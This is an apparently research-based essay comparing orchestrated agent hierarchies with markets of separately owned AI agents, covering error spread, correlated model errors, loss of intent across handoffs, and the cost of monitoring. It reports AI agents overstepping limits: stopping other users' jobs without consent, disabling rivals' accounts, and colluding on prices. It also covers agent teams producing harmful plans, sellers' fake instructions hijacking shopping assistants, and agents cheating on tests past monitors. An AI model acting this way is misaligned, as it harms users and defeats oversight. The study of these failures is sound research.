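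The kinds of mistakes agents made are better evidence that checking works. Agents contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8% when working independently, 11.5% in debates and 9.1% under an orchestrator. They left out facts established earlier at rates of 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having agents check one another's work at all, and an orchestrator added a smaller improvement over debate. Coordination became harder in the mixed arrangement, where subagents had an orchestrator but could also message one another. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% there, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone.

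None of this compares a hierarchy with a market. The debating agents formed a peer network, and the independent agents are a poor stand-in for a market because a buyer would normally check what it bought before using it.

### Errors that start at the hub

An orchestrator can stop a subagent's mistake, but it also talks to every subagent, so its own mistakes can reach all of them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this in much the same way that epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted a false claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability *β*. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*, perhaps because it noticed a contradiction. A rare false claim grows if

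*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

where *ρ* measures how well connected the network is. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing which agents read which.)

Among five fully connected agents, each agent's message reaches four others, so one false claim leads to about 4*β* new ones in the next round, and *ρ* is 4. With one hub and four workers, a false claim that starts at the hub also leads to about 4*β* new ones, but the workers can pass it back only to the hub, so the following round multiplies the number of false claims by just *β*. The number grows by a factor of 4*β*² over the two rounds, or 2*β* per round, so *ρ* is 2.

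If agents drop 20% of their false claims each round, an error will grow among the fully connected agents when *β* is above 0.05, and around the hub when *β* is above 0.10. For a given *β*, the hub network is therefore harder for an error to take over. But *β* was not the same in the two networks when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real runs:

| | One hub, four workers | Five fully connected agents |
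|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (*ρ*) | 2 | 4 |
| Fitted chance of passing it on (*β*) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Fitted chance of dropping it (*δ*) | 0 | 0.025 |
| *β* × *ρ* | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| Agents reached after five rounds | 100% | 98.2% |

Agents around a hub were nearly twice as likely to pick up what they read, which almost cancelled the advantage of having fewer connections. One possible reason is that a worker with a single source of information has nothing to compare it with.

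These fitted values describe copying better than belief, because the "error" in this experiment was a meaningless codeword and an agent counted as infected once it repeated the codeword. The agents had no reason to reject it, so a *δ* close to zero is unsurprising. The growth condition is also a poor guide for small groups. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, no message returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the condition predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain of five.

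Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the instructions of the agent that started the work, in systems built with six popular software frameworks. With five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and with the sixth, 89.2% did. Several systems included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the error. However, agents usually trust their instructions, so this test is closer to giving an orchestrator a false brief than to an ordinary mistake.

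In a hierarchy, an error tends to spread further when it begins at the centre. In two systems with a central agent, an error planted at the centre always reached the whole system. When the error began with a worker, the average infection rate was 15.9% in one system and 9.7% in the other. If the lawsuits subagent confuses the company with another of a similar name, the orchestrator has a good chance of containing the mistake, but if the orchestrator's brief contains the wrong name, all the subagents will probably research the wrong company.

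This fits the results of the scaling study. Kim and colleagues' orchestrators reduced errors by checking the subagents' output, whereas Xie and colleagues' hubs started with the error and passed it down to agents that had no authority to correct them. A second agent would therefore be more useful checking the orchestrator's brief against the original request than checking the subagents' findings again.

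A checker also needs the power to stop a message. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that breaks each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictions back for correction. In tests with planted falsehoods, the final result was free of the falsehood in 2.2% of runs without protection, and in 3.1% when the software screened claims but didn't block or return the false ones. An orchestrator can stop errors throughout a job, while a buyer can do so mainly on delivery.

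In a market, suppliers working on different parts of the report would not normally read one another's work. A supplier's error or correction could reach the other parts only if the buyer used it to write new orders, so both would probably spread more slowly than in a hierarchy. Markets also have hubs, such as a platform that keeps every supplier's record or an evaluator that judges everyone's work, and an error there could affect thousands of buyers. Xie and colleagues didn't test agents with separate owners, so nobody yet knows how large these effects are.

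### Rival suppliers that run the same model

Two screeners are better than one only if they make different mistakes. For instance, two suppliers with different names, prices and owners may both run Claude and overlook the same lawsuit for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

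That last finding is a problem for markets because competition should push every supplier towards the best models, which tend to make the same mistakes. A market with many suppliers could therefore produce far fewer independent answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

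*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, while the best model alone was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose and Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

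Using models from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, a project for labelling products in online shops, the *SynthAVE* (2026) judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Suppose the firm buys the search of court records from two suppliers, each of which misses a given lawsuit 20% of the time. The chance that both miss it is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8:

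| The two suppliers' errors | Correlation | Both miss the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Like those of models from different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Like those of models from one family | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 20.0% |

A second supplier still helps in every case but the last. But even suppliers using different model families would both miss the lawsuit more than twice as often as independent ones. Labelling products is very different from searching court records, so the real correlations could be higher or lower.

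Using several suppliers helps most when the buyer can tell which of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A buyer with a reliable way to check answers could have come close to that score by trying one supplier after another. Tests can provide that check for code, but combining several suppliers' lists of lawsuits won't reveal a case they all missed.

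Checkers have the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts any wrong answer it would have given too. This was often worse when the judge and worker came from the same company. One of the evaluators on Virtuals Protocol is a Gemini model, so it might miss more mistakes by providers that also run Gemini. In the five-part report, a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the workers might catch half the errors instead of three quarters, which would nearly double the failure rate.

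Shared errors also weaken the second chance that Sah and Stiglitz saw as a strength of polyarchies. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for similar jobs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared errors explain only part of the gap.

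An operator that runs its own agents can choose a checker from a different model family. A buyer may not know which models its suppliers run, and open standards such as A2A don't require suppliers to disclose this. This gives a well-designed hierarchy an advantage, though many operators give it up by using one model for everything. Mixing models can also lower quality. In the scaling study, web research systems that combined different models under an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points below systems made up entirely of the stronger model. In debates, mixing models gained 2.0 points, mostly because of the stronger model in each mix.

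Choosing models from different companies may not be the best way to get variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models share patterns in how they write. Pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much correlated failure on other tests as pairs that shared the most. Differences in the meaning of their answers barely predicted correlated failure. Even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

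All these studies tested models without the tools and records that a supplier adds. A supplier with its own index of court records might find cases that a rival running the same model misses, and two suppliers with different models might both rely on the same incomplete database. The firm could use its decoy companies to check how often two suppliers miss the same lawsuits. If each misses 10 of 50 known lawsuits and their errors are independent, both would miss about two of the same ones. If both miss the same eight, the second supplier adds very little, even if it is cheap.

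## Whether subtasks keep to the overall aim

Agents can do every part of a job competently and still produce something the operator did not want. Suppose the orchestrator asks the customers subagent how satisfied the customers are but doesn't mention that the purchase is secret, so the subagent emails them. Its findings are accurate, but the purchase is no longer secret. Economists explain this kind of failure differently for hierarchies and for markets.

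### How intent gets lost between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is *α* at every handoff, an organization with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handoffs, and the share of the original intent that reaches the bottom is

*α*^(*n* − 1)

If each handoff preserves 90% of the original aim, 81% remains after two handoffs and 73% after three. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl had become a cat after eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's copy. Williamson expected some loss even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and more if they did not.

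Removing layers does not always help, because each manager then has more people to instruct. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives the example of a firm with a hundred workers. Instructions pass through two handoffs if each manager handles ten people, and three if each handles five. If 90% of the original intent survives each handoff with ten people per manager, having five per manager preserves more overall only if closer attention raises that figure above about 93%.

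Williamson later decided that this loss does not by itself explain why firms stop growing, but delegation still causes it. Most agent systems have few layers. Codex by default has a single handoff, from the orchestrator to its subagents, while Cursor's planners and subplanners add more. An operator can also attach an exact copy of the original request to every brief, a remedy that Bartlett's subjects lacked. This uses tokens, and a subagent that has read the whole request may still assume that another agent is responsible for secrecy.

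### Paying for what the buyer can measure

In a market, the supplier may understand the buyer's aim perfectly but have no reason to pursue it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their opening example, teachers who are paid for their students' test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

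Suppose an outside agent has ten hours of computing for the lawsuits part, and the value of its work is the hours it spends finding cases multiplied by the hours it spends analyzing them. An even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25. The firm can count cases more easily than it can judge analysis, so it pays by the case. The agent's owner then has it spend all ten hours finding cases, which is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

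A fixed fee removes the reason to favour one task over the other. But the owner of an outside agent who receives the same fee for two hours of computing as for ten will be tempted to provide two. The firm's own subagent avoids both problems, because the firm pays for the computing and decides how to use it. Subagents can still come to favour one task if the firm trains or selects them by their scores on a test, as a school might do with its teachers.

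Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as performance on competing tasks gets harder to measure. This may explain why firms in the electronics industry tend to employ their own salespeople when some aspects of selling are hard to measure, and use independent representatives otherwise. It also explains, without relying on asset specificity, why incentives are stronger in markets than inside firms. A firm might keep work in-house simply because it can't tell from outside whether the work is good.

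In their model, it is also better to group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving one worker the easily measured tasks and another the rest. This supports outsourcing the search of court records and keeping the assessment of the cases in-house. The firm can test the search with decoy companies, but it has no similar test of whether an assessment took the firm's real reasons for the purchase into account.

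### The same model alone and in an organization

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a group of agents stays within limits that the same model stays within when it works alone. They used 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases brought by US federal agencies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits. The lender Countrywide had once done this through discriminatory lending.

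In the consulting organizations, agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate the discussion itself. A language model then graded each proposal's business value and ethics, using principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

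With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations' proposals scored higher than the single agent's on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a 1-to-7 scale. Part of the ethics gap arose because the single agent refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. In an organization, agents that were willing to continue stopped emailing those that refused. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

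A language model grader might give higher scores to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' 0.38. The model's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, so the human ratings confirm the gap but make it somewhat smaller. The raters were crowdworkers, so their agreement reflects ordinary moral judgement rather than expertise in law or ethics.

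The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating everyone would cost too much. For these tasks, the scores came from running the programs. The table shows how much higher or lower organizations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

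| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two tasks. On the third, single agents and organizations became more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but little or no gap with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

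The transcripts suggest that agents with narrow tasks ignored whatever their instructions left out. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those preparing financial projections or searching the web mostly did not. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy.

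This resembles Williamson's loss of intent, but the number of layers does not seem to be the main cause. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 flat and hierarchical consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents each, and structure made little difference to their scores. Dividing the work apparently caused most of the problem, regardless of who divided it. If so, a buyer that splits a job among outside suppliers should expect the same problem.

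### When safety is nobody's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running a more uniform team on the news and sepsis tasks. One manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another, but all nine agents could read the shared files.

On the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, and the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals.

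With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models tested, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the same model's team results on another task.

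Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent in the run had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents passed the problem to others or explained it away, and had to support each finding with a quotation.

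They then estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, before and after adjusting for those three behaviours. If adjusting shrinks the advantage, the behaviours may account for it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Left after adjustment | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
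| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The 84% figure probably exaggerates how much the analysis explains. Accounting for testing and noticing harm reduced the single agent's advantage only from 24.1 to 16.8 points, and most of the remaining drop came from whether an agent tried to fix the problem. A program that somebody tried to make safer will usually be safer, so this nearly restates the result. The reader judging each run also knew its outcome in advance. The analysis does show that teams often failed to act on problems that a single agent running the same model would have tried to fix. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

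Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues could not reliably close the gap with separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, or review by the manager, even when they added instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer who approves one module at a time may never see the finished program fail. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and each agent may have assumed that another was watching for harm.

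The group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models, but not reliably across tasks. A chat lets any agent report a problem but doesn't make any agent responsible for doing so. Agents may also fail to mention what only they know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed decisions where the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice and facts known to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

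The best remedy combined two changes. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote a document stating what safety required of the whole system, and every coder received it. The manager also made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task for each of the five models. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind.

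The two changes seem to solve different problems. The document keeps the overall aim from getting lost in handoffs, as attaching the original request to every brief would, and it made coders more cautious within their own modules. But it barely changed how often anyone tested the whole program, whereas the lead did change this. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor telling them to report concerns to the manager worked reliably. This fits another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, that just one agent should be responsible for each task.

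The lead agent probably needs real powers as well as a title. Anthropic had swarms of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Making one agent the "CEO" did little to improve coordination or the games, which were bad under every arrangement.

A buyer would find it harder to appoint such a lead, because one supplier can't normally change another's work. Paying all the suppliers for the joint result would not replace the lead. If eight suppliers share a bonus equally and one spends 10 on a fix that adds 40 to the bonus, it gets back only 5, so it leaves the problem alone. The buyer could instead pay one supplier to test and repair the assembled program, and require the other seven, in their contracts, to let it change their work.

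### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams all worked for one operator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on something the users shared. It compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which are much closer to current models than Opus 4.1 is.

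In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams were more passive. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

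GPT and Qwen agents were instead too active. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so the group's score can rise while individual users are treated badly.

The gap was smaller when four users' agents competed to get code into a release before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 92% and 93%. In the third setting, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic. When information about each patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not send messages and relied on the clinic's shared notes.

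Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value helped the token-sharing teams outperform the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator did not receive those instructions, so this does not show that a team would beat a coordinator given equally good instructions.

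A lead made almost no difference in the fourth setting, where personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking that had to honour one user's special request. The assistant that placed the order had nearly always received the request but often hadn't read it yet. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 47.4% with a lead in charge of checkout. Blocking checkout until the assistant had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

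None of these settings had prices, so the results are evidence against having separate agents share something for free, rather than against markets. Prices could help with the token budget, as charging for the crowded link did in Wellman's shipping example, because an agent that had to pay for tokens would have a reason to give up an unimportant job. However, the users would need comparable budgets, or the richest researcher's trivial job could displace a poorer one's urgent job.

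If users' goals are incompatible, their agents may attack one another. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A single operator could have prevented the conflict by choosing the language first.

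### What happened in simulated markets

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market where assistants shopped for customers and other agents sold for restaurants or building contractors. A customer gained the value of a purchase minus its price, but only if the purchase met every requirement. When given the three best matches for each request, assistants running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

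When assistants received 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Assistants also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards sellers for answering quickly rather than for improving their products. This is a version of the measured-pay problem, caused by the buyer's habits instead of its contract.

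Bansal and colleagues also let sellers try to manipulate the assistants with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and text posing as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the fake instructions often diverted all of these models' payments to the manipulator. An agent that serves its user faithfully in a hierarchy may therefore end up serving a seller instead in a market, because it has to read what sellers write.

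*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether sellers could keep a market going. Five agents sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and each customer compared three of them and bought from the cheapest. 87% of sellers using Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those using GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after cutting prices below cost. The remaining sellers then charged more than three times their costs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no seller went bankrupt and prices settled at about twice cost. Letting customers compare more sellers made bankruptcies more common. These figures come from only three runs per condition.

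In a second market, for used cars, one dishonest seller operated under several names and replaced any name whose reputation fell too low. When it controlled 9 of the 12 names, it took only 10% to 17% of revenue, so buyers avoided most of the fraud. But they also made about 40% fewer bids than when the dishonest seller controlled three names, so honest sellers lost business too.

Anthropic found the opposite failure in a similar pricing game. Three to eight agents resold a product they had bought at the same wholesale price, with instructions to maximize their own profits. When they could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk, they still colluded by matching one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. Economists would expect competition to push the prices of identical products down to about cost. Anthropic's sellers kept prices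 above that level, while many of Karten and colleagues' sellers went below cost. The two studies used different models and rules, so it isn't clear which difference determines whether agents collude or ruin one another.

Agents also have trouble with a simpler kind of market, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers. Human traders in a double auction usually reach the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models approach it less well than markets of people.

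In each of these markets, the sellers' instructions were mostly to make money, and many tried to. Nobody was responsible for keeping the market honest or stable, which resembles the sepsis teams' problem on a larger scale. A firm buying from such a market can write secrecy or safety requirements into its own contracts, but it can't instruct competing suppliers not to match prices.

### The missing comparison

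No published study appears to have compared how well an orchestrator with subagents and a market of separately owned agents keep to the overall aim when both are given the same task and models. Fradkin and Krishnan's comparison of bidding with a central router came closest in design, but it used an internal auction, and its coding tests could not detect harm outside what they checked.

Other studies cover parts of the question. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents that negotiate freely with agents that submit to a central matching procedure, both ways of running a market. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compares groups with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but does not include a market. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests six models on hazardous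 tasks, alone and in pairs where one model instructs the other. Even the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused only 59% of the 49 tasks when working alone, so a study of delegation needs a single-model baseline to avoid attributing to delegation what the model would do anyway.

The sepsis task would suit the missing experiment. In one version, the manager would assign the eight modules to its own coders, as before. In a second, it would buy them from separate suppliers and pay for each module that passed its tests. In a third, part of the payment would depend on how many sepsis cases the finished program caught. If the first two versions missed the same number of patients, the likely cause would be dividing the work. If the second missed more than the first, and the third did about as well as the first, the cause would probably be paying only for passed tests. Each version should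 also run with and without a safety lead.

The suppliers would need real owners, or at least software that adjusts each agent's model, instructions and computing budget to raise its profit over many rounds. A model that is only told it has a bank balance might behave just like an employee. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for agents, already has some of the necessary parts. Its contractors choose how capable a model to use and how much reasoning to pay for. They always get half the agreed price, and the buyer decides whether to release the rest. Contractors can save money by doing worse work, and researchers could test whether they cut back first on whatever the buyer doesn't check.

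## What monitoring costs in each arrangement

In a market, suppliers can save money by skimping on whatever the buyer doesn't check, and in a hierarchy the operator's own agents can cut corners too. Checking costs money in both arrangements, and one well-known theory holds that firms exist because of this cost.

### Why joint work needs a monitor

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) gives the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks together. Anyone can count the crates they load, but the count doesn't show how hard each man lifted. If they share the pay equally, a man who eases off gets all the benefit of resting but bears only half the resulting loss in pay. Both therefore work less hard than they would if each could see and pay for the other's effort.

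Alchian and Demsetz's remedy for slacking is a specialist who watches the work itself and can change who is on the team. This monitor might also slack off, so the monitor keeps whatever income is left after paying everyone else. They regarded this arrangement as the essence of the classical firm. A buyer who can easily measure each person's output can pay for that output instead.

Workers can hire their own monitor. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) repeats a story about men who pulled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer whipped them. When an American passenger demanded that the captain stop him, the captain replied that the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. Suppliers with separate owners could similarly hire a checker together. *Just for fun theory of firm 9* (2009) also points out that joint work can't explain every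 firm, since there are more firms than a theory based on it would predict.

The company report is joint work in this sense. If it leaves out the patent suit, the firm can't tell from the report alone whether the lawsuits agent missed the case or the case was dropped in the write-up. In a hierarchy, the operator keeps any savings and so has a reason to monitor well. The orchestrator does most of the daily checking but keeps none of the savings, so how carefully it checks depends on its model and instructions.

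### What an operator and a buyer can see

| | Operator, about its own subagents | Buyer, about an outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Yes | Yes |
| Progress | Every step | Whatever updates the supplier sends |
| Searches, commands and other tool calls | Yes, if it keeps logs | Only if the contract requires it |
| Model and instructions | Yes | Only what the supplier discloses |
| Tokens used | Yes, because it pays for them | Usually not |

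Suppose an agent should search twelve courts and searches only two. The operator can see this in the log, but a buyer sees only the list of lawsuits.

The A2A standard lets a supplier send status updates along with the result, but Xiong and colleagues expect serious commercial use to need fuller records than the standard guarantees. A buyer could demand a contract that requires the supplier to share its agent's log. The supplier might refuse because the log reveals its methods, and a dishonest supplier could edit the log before sharing it.

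An operator can store logs cheaply, but reading them is not always cheap. If a monitoring model costs $1 per million tokens, reading a 50,000-token transcript once costs 5 cents. This adds to the cost of the extra turns that coordination requires.

A quick reading will miss some cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times and still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful cheat that its AI tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

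Planted tests avoid some of this uncertainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. An operator could plant similar shortcuts in its subagents' tasks. A buyer can't see the steps, but it can still use its decoy companies.

### How often a buyer has to check

Suppose a supplier charges $2 to search court records and could save $0.40 by skipping some courts. The buyer checks a share *q* of the jobs at random after delivery, and refuses to pay if it finds that the supplier skimped. If *g* is the gain from skimping and *L* is what the supplier loses when caught, honest work is more profitable when

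*q* × *L* > *g*

With only the fee at stake, *q* has to be above 0.40 / 2, so the buyer must check more than one job in five. If a check costs $0.50, this adds an average of about $0.10 per job, compared with $0.50 if the buyer checked every job.

The share falls if the supplier forfeits a deposit when caught, and rises if some payment is guaranteed, as in the Diagon simulation, where contractors always keep half of the price.

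| What the supplier loses if caught | Share of jobs to check | Checking cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (half the fee is guaranteed) | 40% | $0.20 |
| $2 (the whole fee) | 20% | $0.10 |
| $4 (the fee and a $2 deposit) | 10% | $0.05 |
| $8 (the fee and a $6 deposit) | 5% | $0.025 |

These figures hold only if a check always detects skimping. If a check detects it only half the time, every share and cost in the table doubles. If half the fee is also guaranteed, the buyer would have to check 80% of jobs.

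Large deposits also make each mistake by the checker cost an honest supplier more. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the honest work it examines. With no deposit, an honest supplier loses $2 about once every 100 jobs. With a $6 deposit and fewer checks, it loses $8 about once every 400 jobs. The average loss is 2 cents a job either way, but a small supplier may find the larger, rarer loss harder to bear.

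Deterrence does little to prevent honest mistakes. A buyer that checks 5% of jobs will catch few accidental omissions, so if missing one lawsuit could ruin a purchase, it should check that search regardless of the rate the formula gives.

### Reputation and new names

A supplier's reputation can reduce the need for checking, just as a deposit can. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $0.30 per job and would lose 20 future jobs if caught. Being caught would then cost it another $6 in lost profit, so the buyer again needs to check only 5% of its work.

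If the owner can register again under a new name and win just as many jobs, that $6 disappears and the buyer must again check one job in five. The dishonest seller in *Agent Bazaar* relied on this, replacing any name whose reputation had fallen too low. The deterrent is the difference between what the old name would have earned and what a new one will earn.

A platform can increase that difference by sending less work to new names or by charging them a deposit, like Miller and Drexler's bond. Both measures also burden honest newcomers, which weakens one of the main arguments for markets, that new suppliers can enter easily. Unlike reputation, deposits also deter a supplier that plans to leave the market after its next job.

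### Ranking agents by buyers' reports

Reputation also requires buyers to share what they know. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a way to do this without revealing the work itself:

1. Every hour or day, each buyer sends the platform a signed summary for each supplier and type of task. It gives the number of jobs, the number that succeeded, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk.
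2. Suppliers may confirm how many jobs they received, which makes invented jobs easier to spot.
3. The platform audits about 1% to 5% of these relationships and penalizes false reports. New names start with little influence.
4. It calculates one score for how much other agents use a supplier and another for how well the supplier performs. As in PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, a link from a highly ranked agent counts for more.
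5. It combines the two scores as usage^*p* × competence^(1 − *p*), where *p* sets the weight given to usage.

For example, suppose *p* is 0.5. A popular supplier with a usage score of 0.6 and a competence score of 0.2 gets 0.35. A less popular one with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.39 and ranks higher.

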